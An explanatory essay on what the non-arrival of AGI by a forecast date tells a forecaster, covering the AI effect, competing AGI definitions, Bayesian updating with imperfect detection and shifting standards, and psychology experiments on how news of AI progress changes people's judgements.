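# Moving Goalposts and the AI Effect: What the Non-Arrival of AGI Tells a Forecaster

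## What it means to say that AGI has not arrived

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a machine with broad, roughly human-level ability. The word "general" distinguishes it from programs that do only one thing, such as reading postcodes or playing checkers, however well they do it. Researchers have been predicting since the 1950s when such a machine, under various names, will exist, and many of their dates have passed. How much a forecaster can learn from a missed date depends on whether the term used in the prediction has kept its meaning since.

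If a forecaster in 2010 expected AGI by 2025, and 2025 ended without any generally accepted announcement of it, the usual response is to move the estimate later, say to 2040. This is good reasoning for many events. Someone who expected astronauts on Mars by 2025 has learned something from their absence, because everyone agrees on what a Mars landing is and nobody could have missed one. For the same reasoning to work for AGI, "AGI" must describe the same event in 2025 as it did in 2010, and there must be a record that would reliably have shown the event if it had happened.

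In 1967 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, announced that "within a generation, the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". Thirty-five years later, *There's more to AI than meets the eye* (Prospect, 2002) found no sign of HAL, the talking computer in the film *2001*, on which Minsky had advised, and said that the AI project seemed to have failed abjectly. It then listed what the project had produced, including phones dialled by voice, machines that sorted handwritten mail, and neural networks that looked for fraud at nine of the ten largest American credit-card companies. All of this had once counted as AI research, but once each piece became a useful product, people decided that it had never been AI. Prospect concluded that the project was a flop as an attempt to build a general mind, but an outstanding success as an attempt to get machines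 to do what used to need a human one.

This doesn't make Minsky's forecast right, since he clearly had something like HAL in mind. But a forecaster who judged how far the field still had to go by the lack of anything called AI in 2002 would have missed a good deal of progress.

### The AI effect

The AI effect is the tendency to stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. Its standard statements come from three people, who meant slightly different things.

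Pamela McCorduck, who wrote the history *Machines Who Think*, described how people outside the field reacted whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers. There was a "chorus of critics to say, 'That's not thinking'" (quoted in the technology weblog Daring Fireball, 2016). In a short piece for the website Edge, McCorduck attributed the dispute to the "social, not scientific, definition" of thinking. She believed it was dying out because the intellectuals who took their identity mainly from their intelligence had grown too old to press the question with conviction.

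The best-known version comes from the computer scientist Larry Tesler, who is usually misquoted as saying that artificial intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet. In *CV*, Tesler wrote that what he actually said, around 1970, was "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". The misquotation is about the label of a research field, and finished projects can lose that label without anyone changing their mind about intelligence. Tesler was talking about intelligence itself. He explained that many people define humanity partly by an intelligence they believe is unique to humans, so they conclude that whatever a machine or an animal can do must be something else. Taken literally, his sentence makes machine intelligence impossible by definition, because any ability would stop counting as intelligence once a machine had it. A forecaster who used this definition would therefore learn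 nothing from the fact that AGI has not arrived.

Prospect quotes Rodney Brooks, an AI researcher at MIT, as saying of AI that "every time we figure out a piece of it, it stops being magical." Alan Turing made much the same observation in a 1948 report, quoted in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025). He wrote that when we can explain and predict an object's behaviour "we have little temptation to imagine intelligence". One person might therefore consider an object intelligent while another, who had found out its rules, would not. Gonçalves thinks this is one reason Turing wanted ordinary people to judge his machines, since he expected experts to explain the intelligence away.

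These remarks are aphorisms and do not establish that the effect is common. Tesler and Brooks also had a stake in the matter, since they worked in computing and saw its achievements discounted. Under Gonçalves's definition, people first assume that a task requires intelligence, while machines fail at it, and then reclassify the task once a machine succeeds. Evidence for the effect would have to show the same people doing both. If one group of critics proposed checkers as a test and a different group scoffed when a program played it well, nobody changed their mind. Someone who does change their mind may have good grounds. When a program wins a game by brute search, people learn that winning does not take the abilities they had assumed.

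Moving the goalposts means changing the standard for success after somebody has met the old one, whether the new standard is harder or easier. Definitional drift is a broader term for any change over time in what people take a milestone's name to mean, whether or not they notice the change or have good reasons for it.

### The ELIZA effect

People also make the opposite mistake. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist largely by turning the user's statements back into questions. Some users thought it understood them. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) describes the "ELIZA effect" as the tendency to attribute human characteristics, such as intelligence or consciousness, to AI systems that mimic typical human behaviour just well enough.

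As *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) recounts, Weizenbaum was already interested in how users read intelligent play into a simple algorithm when he wrote his first paper in 1962. The paper was little more than two pages long and described a program that played the board game gomoku. He titled it "How to make a computer appear intelligent", with the stress on "appear".

Gonçalves calls the AI effect the "conceptual dual" of the ELIZA effect. Turing's two observers fit this description, since the one who doesn't know a machine's rules is liable to see too much intelligence in it, and the one who knows them is liable to see too little. The AI effect leads people to leave a real arrival of AGI out of the record, while the ELIZA effect leads them to enter one that didn't happen. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel. Specialists are most likely to miss an arrival, and people using a new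 system for the first time are most likely to report a false one, so the record at any moment depends on whose opinions go into it.

### Two families of definition

Nobody can call either reaction an error without saying what the real thing would be. Weizenbaum remarked in his 1962 paper that perhaps most workers in the field had come to see pursuing a definition as "a sterile activity", at least for the time being. Things have not improved much. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) describes an "Illusion of Consensus", in which the term is so familiar that everyone seems to mean the same thing by it, while opinions about what it refers to differ vastly.

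The term "AGI" is fairly new. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel writes that Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, used it in a 1997 article on future technology and its risks. Goertzel says he had not yet heard of that article when Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested the term to him as a book title around 2002. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023) instead credits Goertzel, Legg and their colleague Peter Voss with coining the term together, when AI research had narrowed to solving one type of problem after another.

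A functional definition of AGI is based on what a system can do. Gubrud's was already functional. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* quotes him as requiring, among other things, that the systems be usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gave the most influential example in its Charter, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) dates to 2018. The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

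The Charter's definition is hard to apply because it gives no procedure for measuring its terms. "Most" could mean most occupations, most hours worked or most wages paid. "Economically valuable work" includes plumbing and nursing as well as programming, unless the person applying the definition decides otherwise, and the range of valuable work changes as machines take over parts of it.

The wording of a definition can also fail to capture the idea of generality. One definition that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues collect says that real human-level AI would imply that machines could do most of the tasks people are paid to do. But machines that could do those tasks would not necessarily be human-level AI. In *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI companies, points out that one could imagine replacing every job one at a time, each with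 its own specialised system, and that this would be impressive without being general. His point does not depend on his wider views.

OpenAI's wording has also varied. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". A system could meet that description while doing little of the world's paid work, because it has no hands or isn't allowed to do the work. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, restated the company's mission to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity but did not define AGI.

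Under a benchmark-based definition, AGI has arrived when a system reaches set scores on specified tests. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis came close to such a definition in 2023, when they proposed a list of tasks for a bet offered to Elon Musk. A system would have to watch a film and accurately explain what was happening, including the characters' motives and the plot twists. It would also have to do the same with novels and work as a competent cook in any kitchen. The hardest task was to convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a symbolic form a computer can check.

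These tasks have no pass marks. To turn them into a benchmark-based definition, somebody would have to specify, for example, that a single system must answer 90 per cent of a fixed set of questions about films it has not seen before, cook twenty named dishes to the satisfaction of three judges, and convert a given share of a fixed set of proofs. Two people who disagree completely about the nature of intelligence could then still agree on whether a system had passed.

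Definitions that use a fixed list of test scores make this agreement possible by relying on proxies, measurable tests that stand in for abilities that can't be measured directly. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that benchmarks are a poor guide to performance in real use, because test material leaks into training data and developers tune their systems to the test. A system could therefore reach every score on the list and still lack the ability the list was supposed to detect. They also cite a proposal by François Chollet, who designed the ARC series of reasoning tests, that doesn't use a fixed list. By his criterion, AGI will exist when people can no longer create tests that are easy for humans and impossible for AI. Someone applying this criterion can replace a beaten test with a new one without moving the goalposts.

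Marcus himself thinks the meaning of AGI has been reasonably clear for a long time. He offers a definition that Goertzel and Legg agreed to in 2023 and Voss also accepted, under which AGI is any flexible, general intelligence with resourcefulness and reliability at least "comparable" to those of people. The changes he complains of mostly make AGI easier to reach, which is the reverse of the AI effect. The agreement is some evidence for his view, given who was party to it. But "comparable" is loose enough that people who accept the definition can still disagree about whether a particular machine meets it. Marcus and Davis evidently thought concrete tests were needed as well.

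### Three meanings of "not arrived"

For the forecaster whose date has passed, "AGI has not arrived" can describe any of the following situations.

1. Not crossed: no system has reached the threshold that the forecaster had in mind.
2. Crossed but not recognised: a system has reached that threshold, and people have not accepted that it did.
3. Not tested: nobody has run the test that would settle the matter.

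A forecaster can infer a later date for AGI only if the threshold has not been crossed. Some of the people who popularised the term believe it hasn't. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that a truly intelligent system should not have to take in the entire Internet, and should learn much better than people do from much less reading. Goertzel told Musser that the newest model he had used still lacked a creative spark. If the forecaster's 2010 definition included learning from little data, Bach's complaint is a reason to say that the threshold remains uncrossed. If it didn't, his complaint adds a new requirement, and the old forecast has to be judged without it.

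Some serious people have claimed that a system has already crossed the AGI threshold without being recognized. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived, because language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Musser, writing in September 2026 after OpenAI had suggested that its latest model might be AGI, concludes that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while by others AI systems still lack essential faculties. Marcus calls the 2023 argument a premature declaration of victory. He objects that the models could not reliably write a biography without making things up, or play grandmaster-level chess without illegal moves. This is a fair objection to the claim that the models were competent at nearly everything, but it has less force against a definition that required only breadth,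 and Agüera y Arcas does treat generality and level of ability as separate dimensions. The dispute is hard to settle today because it depends on which definition people held beforehand, and most of them never wrote one down.

AI's successes can also go unrecognised without anyone raising the standard for what counts as AI. According to Prospect, researchers had been dropping the label "AI" since the late 1980s in favour of narrower names such as neural networks, so a reader looking for those successes would have had to search under other names.

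The easiest case to overlook is a test that nobody has run. Gonçalves writes that John McCarthy and Minsky accepted Turing's test as a definition of the problem but never contemplated running it. Any list of tests may also go unrun. Somebody has to find the unseen films, write the questions, pay for the kitchens and the judges, and get access to the best available system. Until then, the record will show no pass, whether or not a machine could manage one. The lack of a test is perhaps weak evidence that no machine would pass, since people are more inclined to test a system that looks likely to succeed, but cost and lack of interest can explain it just as well.

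A forecaster should respond differently to each of these situations. If no system has crossed the threshold, the original date was too early and there is a case for a later one. If a system crossed it and nobody recognized it, the forecast was correct and moving the date would make it worse. If nobody ran the test, the forecaster has learned little about the machines, and either of the other two situations may be true. Someone told only that AGI has not arrived cannot tell which situation holds, so that report should shift the odds less than a report that nobody has landed on Mars would.

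The main worry depends on the definition of AGI. A functional definition such as the Charter's has no agreed measurement, so the record consists of people's opinions, which both the AI effect and the ELIZA effect can bias. A definition that specifies test scores in writing avoids most of this bias, provided that somebody administers the tests and nobody changes the pass marks.

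## How much non-arrival tells a forecaster when the definition can move

Suppose a forecaster has written down one definition of AGI and thinks two views of how quickly machines will meet it are equally likely. On the "soon" view, there is a 70% chance that some system meets the definition within five years. On the "late" view, the chance is 10%. Five years pass and the result is non-arrival, meaning that no record shows AGI as reached by that date. The forecaster should now lean towards "late", but how far depends on how good the record is.

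### A fixed definition and a perfect record

In the easy case, everybody keeps the forecaster's definition and nobody could miss AGI's arrival. Non-arrival then has a probability of 0.3 under "soon" and 0.9 under "late". The likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other, is 0.3/0.9, or one third. By Bayes' rule, the forecaster multiplies the earlier odds by this ratio. Even odds become one to three, and the probability of "soon" falls from 50% to 25%.

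The philosopher Elliott Sober analyses absent evidence in the same way, and defines the strength of evidence by the likelihood ratio. His central example is the search for fossils intermediate between two species. If finding one would support the hypothesis that the species share an ancestor, then failing to find one must count against it at least slightly. How much it counts depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Where fossils seldom form and few people have dug, the ratio is so close to 1 that a failed search hardly matters. The slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is therefore strictly false, though often nearly true.

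### A record that can miss an arrival

Let d be the detection probability, the chance that the record shows AGI as reached, given that a system has crossed the original threshold. If p is the chance of a crossing, a recorded arrival needs both a crossing and its recognition, which together have probability d·p. So

probability of no recorded arrival = 1 − d·p

With d = 0.5, the probability of non-arrival is 1 − 0.35 = 0.65 under "soon" and 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 under "late". The table gives results for several values of d.

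| d | Non-arrival under "soon" | Non-arrival under "late" | Likelihood ratio | "Soon" afterwards | Chance that a system has already crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 25% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.91 | 0.41 | 29% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 41% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 48% | 38% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 40% |

When the record catches nine crossings in ten (d = 0.9), non-arrival is almost as informative as it would be with a perfect record. At d = 0.5 the forecaster's update is almost two thirds smaller, and at d = 0.1 the forecaster learns almost nothing.

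A forecaster who defends "soon" by claiming that the definition has moved must also accept a substantial chance that some existing system meets the old definition. The last column gives this chance, which at d = 0.1 is 38% overall and 68% if "soon" is true. The forecaster should be able to name the candidate systems and check them against the original definition. If none of them comes close, the old threshold probably hasn't been crossed, and the forecaster can't dismiss the record of non-arrival as unreliable.

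Ecologists have used this formula for more than twenty years, because animals are easy to miss. MacKenzie, Nichols and colleagues (2002), in *Estimating Site Occupancy Rates When Detection Probabilities Are Less Than One*, calculated the probability that five visits to a site find nothing. Either the species lives there and every visitor missed it, or it doesn't live there. For a single visit, adding the probabilities of these two cases gives 1 − d·p. They applied the model to data from volunteers who listened for American toads at 29 wetland sites in Maryland, visiting each an average of nine times. The volunteers heard toads at 10 sites, or 34%. Using the model, the researchers estimated that toads lived at about 49% of the sites, with a wide margin of error. They could estimate this because some visits were silent even at sites where volunteers heard toads on other visits, which showed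 how often listeners miss toads that are there.

A related paper, *Estimating site occupancy, colonization, and local extinction*, warns that ignoring missed detections also biases estimates of colonization, meaning a species' arrival at a site. A forecaster who dates AGI's arrival from when it is first generally recognized risks the same error and will tend to date it too late.

Public health officials face the same problem when they try to establish that a country is free of a disease. *An evaluation of the sensitivity of acute flaccid paralysis surveillance* (Watkins, Martin and colleagues, 2009) examines Australia's system for finding poliovirus, in which doctors report children with sudden limp paralysis and laboratories test their stools. If the virus infected one person in 100,000, the system had about an 8.2% chance of detecting it in a given month. At one in a million, the chance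 was 0.9%. If the monthly results were independent, five years of surveillance would detect the more common infection over 99% of the time and the rarer one about 42% of the time.

A report that a country is free of polio needs to specify a level of infection, so *Surveillance optimisation to detect poliovirus in the pre-eradication era* defines "free" as having an incidence below a threshold fixed in advance. Veterinary epidemiologists also set a threshold for cattle diseases. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* lists four things to settle before surveillance begins: what counts as a case, which population is under study, over what period, and the prevalence the surveillance should be able to detect. Claims that AGI has not arrived rarely specify even what would count as AGI.

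Evidence from years without AGI accumulates much more slowly than evidence from months without polio. If observers had an independent 10% chance each year of recognising a system that had crossed the threshold, they would have a 41% chance over five years. But if they miss it because they now use a harder definition, they will probably still be using that definition next year and miss the system again. The forecaster then learns little from the fifth year without an announcement beyond what they learned from the first.

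People are also likely to make too much of such weak evidence. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. They did not study AGI forecasts, but if the pattern carries over, forecasters will move their dates too far when the record is poor, and not far enough when a well-run test of a fixed definition comes back negative.

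Some philosophers think this approach leaves something out. In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer points out that researchers who study the distant past appeal to missing evidence even when they had little hope of finding any, and argues that these appeals are justified because they provide a scaffold for investigating related hypotheses. A forecaster can sensibly use a missed AGI date in the same way, as a prompt to find out whether anyone ran the relevant test and which definition the judges applied. This doesn't make the missed date stronger evidence, so at d = 0.1 the forecaster should still end up at 48%.

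### When fast progress raises the standard

So far we have assumed that d is the same under both hypotheses, but the AI effect is a reason to doubt that. If "soon" is true, people will spend the five years watching machines acquire one ability after another, and will have many chances to decide that an ability never required intelligence. If "late" is true, there will be less progress overall, so the rare system that does cross the threshold will stand out.

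If d is 0.1 under "soon" and 0.9 under "late", non-arrival has probability 1 − 0.07 = 0.93 under "soon" and 1 − 0.09 = 0.91 under "late". The ratio, 0.93/0.91, is slightly above 1, so non-arrival now raises the probability of "soon" from 50% to 50.5%.

This result requires extreme numbers. Non-arrival favours "soon" only if d·p is smaller under "soon" than under "late". Since p is seven times larger under "soon", d must be less than one-seventh of its value under "late". Even if people under "late" recognised every crossing, people under "soon" would have to overlook more than six in seven. With a milder difference, d = 0.4 under "soon" and 0.8 under "late", the ratio is 0.72/0.92 and the probability of "soon" falls to 44%. A forecaster who takes non-arrival as a sign of fast progress is therefore claiming a very strong AI effect and should have evidence for it.

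The value of d can also be higher under "soon" than under "late". Companies have more reason to pay for tests when their systems look likely to pass, and a system that can do most paid work is hard to ignore once people use it. If d were 0.9 under "soon" and 0.1 under "late", non-arrival would lower the probability of "soon" to 27%, almost as far as a perfect record does.

### False alarms

The ELIZA effect produces the opposite error, an arrival on the record that didn't happen. Let f be the false-alarm probability, the chance that the record shows AGI as reached, given that no system has crossed the original threshold. Then

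probability of a recorded arrival = d·p + f·(1 − p)

If nobody ever declares AGI by mistake and d = 0.5, a recorded arrival has probability 0.35 under "soon" and 0.05 under "late", a ratio of 7. d cancels out of this ratio, so a declaration is strong evidence for "soon" even from a community that misses nearly every crossing.

False alarms quickly weaken the evidence from a declared arrival. At f = 0.2 the two probabilities become 0.35 + 0.06 = 0.41 and 0.05 + 0.18 = 0.23, and the ratio drops to about 1.8. A declared arrival then raises "soon" to 64% instead of 88%, and there is a 37.5% chance that the declaration is wrong and no system has crossed the threshold. Even f = 0.05 cuts the ratio from 7 to 3.8. The ratio falls this much because a crossing is rare under "late", so mistakes make up nearly half of the declarations in that world at f = 0.05 and more than three quarters at f = 0.2.

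Non-arrival is also somewhat weaker evidence. With d = 0.5 and f = 0.2, a forecaster who hears no declaration should put "soon" at 43%, compared with 41% when there are no false alarms. The formula rearranges to f + (d − f)·p, so the record is informative about p only if d and f differ. If people were as likely to declare AGI before the crossing as after it, the forecaster would learn nothing from a declaration or from the lack of one.

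The ecological model of MacKenzie and colleagues assumes that nobody reports a species where it is absent. *Improving occupancy estimation when two types of observational error occur* (Miller, 2011) notes that methods had largely concentrated on missed animals, and it allows for false reports as well. Veterinary surveillance often assumes no false positives too, which is defensible because vets follow up every positive result for a rare disease until they have confirmed it or shown it to be false, as *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches* explains. The assumption may be unreasonable where nobody runs confirmatory tests, and there is no agreed test for confirming a claim to have met a functional definition of AGI.

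### A standard that keeps rising

A single value of d hides the process that makes a definition harder year by year. A simple model brings it out. Let G be the present gap between the best machines and the standard for AGI, and let machines gain g a year on the same scale. Suppose the standard rises too, at a share k of the rate at which machines improve. Each year machines gain g and lose k·g of it to the higher standard, so the gap closes by g(1 − k) a year, and

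time until a system meets the current standard = G / (g(1 − k))

If the gap is 10 units and machines improve by 1 unit a year, they reach a fixed standard (k = 0) in 10 years. They take 20 years if the standard rises half as fast as they improve (k = 0.5), 50 years at k = 0.8, and 100 years at k = 0.9. At k = 1 they never reach it, however fast they improve. If the definition gets easier, k is negative, and at k = −0.5 the wait is under seven years.

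In all these cases the machines cross the original threshold after 10 years. With k = 0.5, for the next decade they meet the definition the forecaster wrote down but fail the one in current use. If the record uses the current standard, d for the original definition is zero throughout that decade.

The model also explains how AGI can seem to stay the same distance away. A forecaster who ignores the rising standard and each year divides the remaining gap by g will at first predict year 10. With k = 0.5, the gap is still 8 units after four years, so the forecaster predicts year 12. After ten years the gap is 5 units, and the prediction is year 15. The predicted date slips by k years for every year that passes, so at k = 1 AGI always seems ten years away.

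A slipping date doesn't prove that anyone raised the standard. If the standard stays fixed and machines improve at half the rate the forecaster believes, the gap closes at the same speed as it would if machines improved at the believed rate and the standard rose half as fast. The predictions slip in the same way in both cases. To tell the two explanations apart, someone has to measure how much the machines have improved against the original standard.

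There is no good reason to assume that k is constant. If people raise the standard in response to progress, k will be larger when g is larger. Suppose k = 0.3 when progress is slow (g = 1) and k = 0.7 when it is fast (g = 2). Machines then meet the current standard in about 14 years with slow progress and about 17 with fast progress, so twice the progress leads to a later arrival.

The model is crude. Nobody has a single scale for both machine ability and the meaning of AGI, and standards probably jump when a machine passes a well-known test. Some of those jumps are justified, because the old test turned out not to require the ability that people cared about. In that case the later date is the right one to wait for, but it is the date of a different event from meeting the old standard.

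### Why successive forecasts should not drift

A forecaster who expects to hold a lower probability next year, averaging over everything that might happen in between, should hold the lower probability now. In the example, before the five years begin and assuming a perfect record, there is a 40% chance of an arrival, which would raise the probability of "soon" to 87.5%, and a 60% chance of non-arrival, which would lower it to 25%. The average is 0.4 × 87.5% + 0.6 × 25% = 50%, which is where the forecaster started. Statisticians call a series with this property a martingale.

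*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) turns the property into a test. It measures the movement of a series of probabilities as the sum of its squared changes, and uncertainty at any moment as π(1 − π), where π is the current probability. For someone who updates correctly, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. The probabilities that over three thousand forecasters gave on nearly 300 geopolitical questions moved about 20% more than the fall in uncertainty could justify, so people can revise too much even on questions about definite events.

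The rule forbids drift on average, but a forecaster may well know the likely direction of the next revision, as Carlsmith (2023) explains in *Predictable updating about AI risk*. In the example, non-arrival is the more probable result, so the probability of "soon" will probably fall. The rule limits the size of such moves. Carlsmith notes that nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their probability for something will later double. A reader's comment under the essay gives the example of a catastrophe that has a 1% chance of happening each year up to 2050. The probability that it ever happens should fall every year until it happens or time runs out.

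Dates are harder to judge. Suppose AGI had a constant 10% chance of arriving each year, so that the expected wait was always 10 years. The expected date would then correctly slip by a year after every year without AGI. At the outset there was a 10% chance of arrival in year 1 and a 90% chance that the expected date would move to year 11, and these average to year 10 (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 11 = 10). People see only the slippage because AGI hasn't arrived. Augenblick and Rabin prove a stronger result, that for any series of expected values there is some process under which a rational person would very probably report that series. Published AGI dates are also usually medians, and today's median need not equal the average of the medians that might follow. To show that a forecaster updated badly, a critic therefore needs a series of probabilities for one event by one date.

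If the definition changes midway, even that isn't enough. Call the event under the old definition A and the event under the new one B, each with the same deadline. The change in the published probability has two parts:

new P(B) − old P(A) = [new P(A) − old P(A)] + [new P(B) − new P(A)]

The first bracket is the effect of news about A and should average zero. The second is the difference between the probabilities of B and A on the same day, given the same information, and need not average zero. If B is strictly harder than A, this difference can never be positive. A forecaster who knows that next year's question will use a much harder definition can predict that the published probability will fall, and will usually be right, without having made any mistake about AI.

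The second part can be very large. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a RAND Corporation report that language models largely drafted under the direction and review of human researchers. It describes a survey in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. That 69-year gap is more than five times the 13 years by which the first date had moved since the previous round. The report also warns against attributing all disagreement to definitions, since people with similar training who look at the same data still disagree widely when they share a definition.

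### Splitting a revision

The same subtraction works for dates. Suppose a forecaster's published median moves from 2035 to 2037 after the forecaster adopts a more demanding definition. AGI now appears to be two years further off. If the forecaster had given a median under both definitions each time, the results might have been as follows.

| | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| Old definition | 2035.0 | 2034.5 |
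| New definition | 2038.0 | 2037.0 |

Under the old definition, the year's news moved the forecast date half a year earlier. Switching to the new definition moved it two and a half years later, so the published date ended up two years later than before. Although progress had been faster than the forecaster expected, the headline gave the impression that it had been slower.

The split depends on the order of subtraction. Someone who changes the definition first, using last year's medians, finds that the change added three years and the news then removed one, which again totals two. Neither order is more correct, so the forecaster should publish all four numbers. A reader can then see that the date moved earlier in both rows without choosing between them.

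The published series contains only last year's median on the old definition and this year's on the new one, so nobody can use it alone to work out how much of the change came from the new definition and how much from changed forecasts. To separate the two, the forecaster has to at least answer under both definitions in the round when the definition changes. This year's median on the old definition is the easiest number to leave out, because people lose interest in a definition once they think they have found a better one.

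### Three remedies

The simplest remedy is to keep a separate forecast for each definition and leave the old ones running until someone has judged them. Each series then describes one event, so the averaging rule applies to its probabilities and non-arrival has a clear meaning. This takes work, because someone has to get access to new systems and test them against a standard that may no longer interest anyone. A forecaster who decides that an old definition was poor can stop using it for decisions and still record whether machines met it.

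For readers who insist on a single number, the forecaster can take a weighted average across definitions. Suppose machines have a 60% chance of meeting an easy definition by 2035, a 30% chance of meeting a harder one and a 10% chance of meeting the hardest. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the combined probability is 0.30 + 0.09 + 0.02 = 41%. The forecaster has to say whether the weights represent how likely a reader is to mean each definition or how much each event matters to a decision. The weights must also stay fixed between forecasting rounds, because changing them shifts the forecast just as changing the definition does, but less visibly. For example, moving 0.2 of the weight from the easiest definition to the hardest lowers the total from 41% to 31% without any new evidence.

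A forecaster can also update on measured progress, without waiting for any arrival. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) forecasts one stated milestone, AI that can fully automate AI research and development. It relies on a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, of the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes half the time. The author had taken seriously some arguments that this length would reach about eight hours by the time GPT-5 came out, but it didn't. It was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024, so progress had sped up, but by less than those arguments implied. The author cut the chance of full automation by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. This update came almost entirely from the measurements, because hardly anybody expected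 full automation so early and its non-arrival therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1.

New measurements can also reverse an update. The author expected doubling times of around 170 days over the following two years. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, though a correction that March lowered recent models' values by up to 20%. Anyone who had moved a forecast date later because of the 2025 figures had a reason to move it partway back.

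This remedy weakens when AI systems improve beyond what the yardstick can measure. METR (May 2026), in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A set of longer tasks would be a new definition of progress, and would need to be used alongside the old one for a period. The measure is also only a proxy. According to the Redwood post, a substantial gap would remain between reliably completing month-long tasks and automating research. Sarma and colleagues suggest deciding in advance which observations should trigger a rethink, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, or substantially automating more than half of AI research.

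### If nobody can measure d

All these formulas need a value for d, which is unknown. MacKenzie and colleagues could estimate how often listeners miss toads because they had many sites and repeated visits. There is only one history of AI, and no agreed case of AGI on which to test the observers. Even with plenty of data, the toad method is unreliable when detection is poor. In MacKenzie and colleagues' simulations, the estimates were reasonable with five or more visits that each had at least a 30% chance of finding the animal, but became unreliable when that chance was 10%.

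Watkins and colleagues faced a milder version of the problem, since they had to judge how well a surveillance system would detect a virus it was not finding. They broke detection into steps, including the chance that an infected child becomes paralysed, that a doctor reports it and that someone takes a stool sample. A forecaster can do the same for AGI. Suppose that once a system crosses the threshold, there is a 70% chance that somebody runs the original test on it, a 90% chance that they publish the result and an 80% chance that the judges apply the original standard. Multiplying these gives d = 0.5. For a functional definition with no agreed test, the last figure might be 20%, which would lower d to 0.13. The inputs are guesses, and unlike the epidemiologists, the forecaster has no confirmed cases elsewhere to check them against. But people can debate each step separately and see how well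 the same steps worked for smaller milestones with written criteria.

A forecaster who can only place d between 0.3 and 0.8 can give "soon" a range of 32% to 45%. If d can differ between "soon" and "late" within that range, the result widens only slightly, to between 31% and 46%. Nearly all the effect comes from d under "soon", because under "late" there is seldom a crossing to miss. A forecaster who thinks d is equally likely to be 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, whichever hypothesis is true, can use the average of 0.5, because 1 − d·p is linear in d.

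The forecaster should write down the range for d before the deadline. Otherwise, anyone whose predicted date has passed can defend the prediction by picking a low enough value of d. If the forecaster would make the same plans at 31% as at 46%, they don't need a more precise estimate of d. If the plans would differ, the most useful next step is to pay somebody to run the original test.

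## Experiments on how news of AI progress changes people's judgements

One reason to expect a low detection probability is that people may raise their standards because machines improve. Experiments can test this on a small scale by randomly assigning some people to read about AI progress and others to read about something else. A later difference between the groups is probably due to the reading.

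The best-known experiments of this kind are in *The AI Effect* (2023), in which Stanford psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin ran five studies with a total of 5,111 participants. The idea came from reactions to AlphaGo, a program that was beating the best human players of the board game Go. According to Simmons's *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (2023), Santoro noticed that people seemed defensive about such milestones and steered the conversation towards what AI couldn't yet do. In social identity theory, people define their own group partly by how it differs from others. Santoro and Monin wondered whether people had come to see AI as one of those other groups, and so would change their idea of what makes someone human to stay different from it.

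### Trees and the AI revolution

The researchers listed 20 human attributes. They thought people share ten of these with AI: using language, using logic, communicating, remembering things, forecasting the future, recognising faces, doing computations, implementing rules, sensing temperatures and detecting sounds. They thought the other ten were distinctively human: having culture, beliefs, desires, a personality, relationships and a sense of humour, being moral, being spiritual, and feeling happiness and love.

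To check this division, they asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were on each attribute. The respondents rated humans higher on all 20, slightly on the shared attributes and much higher on the distinctive ones. They rated humans higher even at doing computations, so the division reflects people's beliefs about machines, which don't always match what machines could do.

In the main experiment, half of about 800 people read an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" and the other half read one about the remarkable attributes of trees. Everyone then rated how essential each of the 20 attributes is to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to distinctive attributes such as personality, morality and relationships.

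The later studies tested other explanations. One examined whether the ratings rose only because people had been thinking of a non-human thing in human terms. Another examined whether participants had guessed what the researchers wanted and answered accordingly. In the last, Santoro and Monin dropped the article and just mentioned that AI was advancing, which was enough to raise the ratings. This makes the finding more robust but also harder to interpret. A critic who dismisses checkers after a program wins at it is reacting to a particular success, but these participants' ratings rose without one. When the comparison group has read about trees, or nothing at all, a reminder that AI exists might have much the same effect as news that it has improved.

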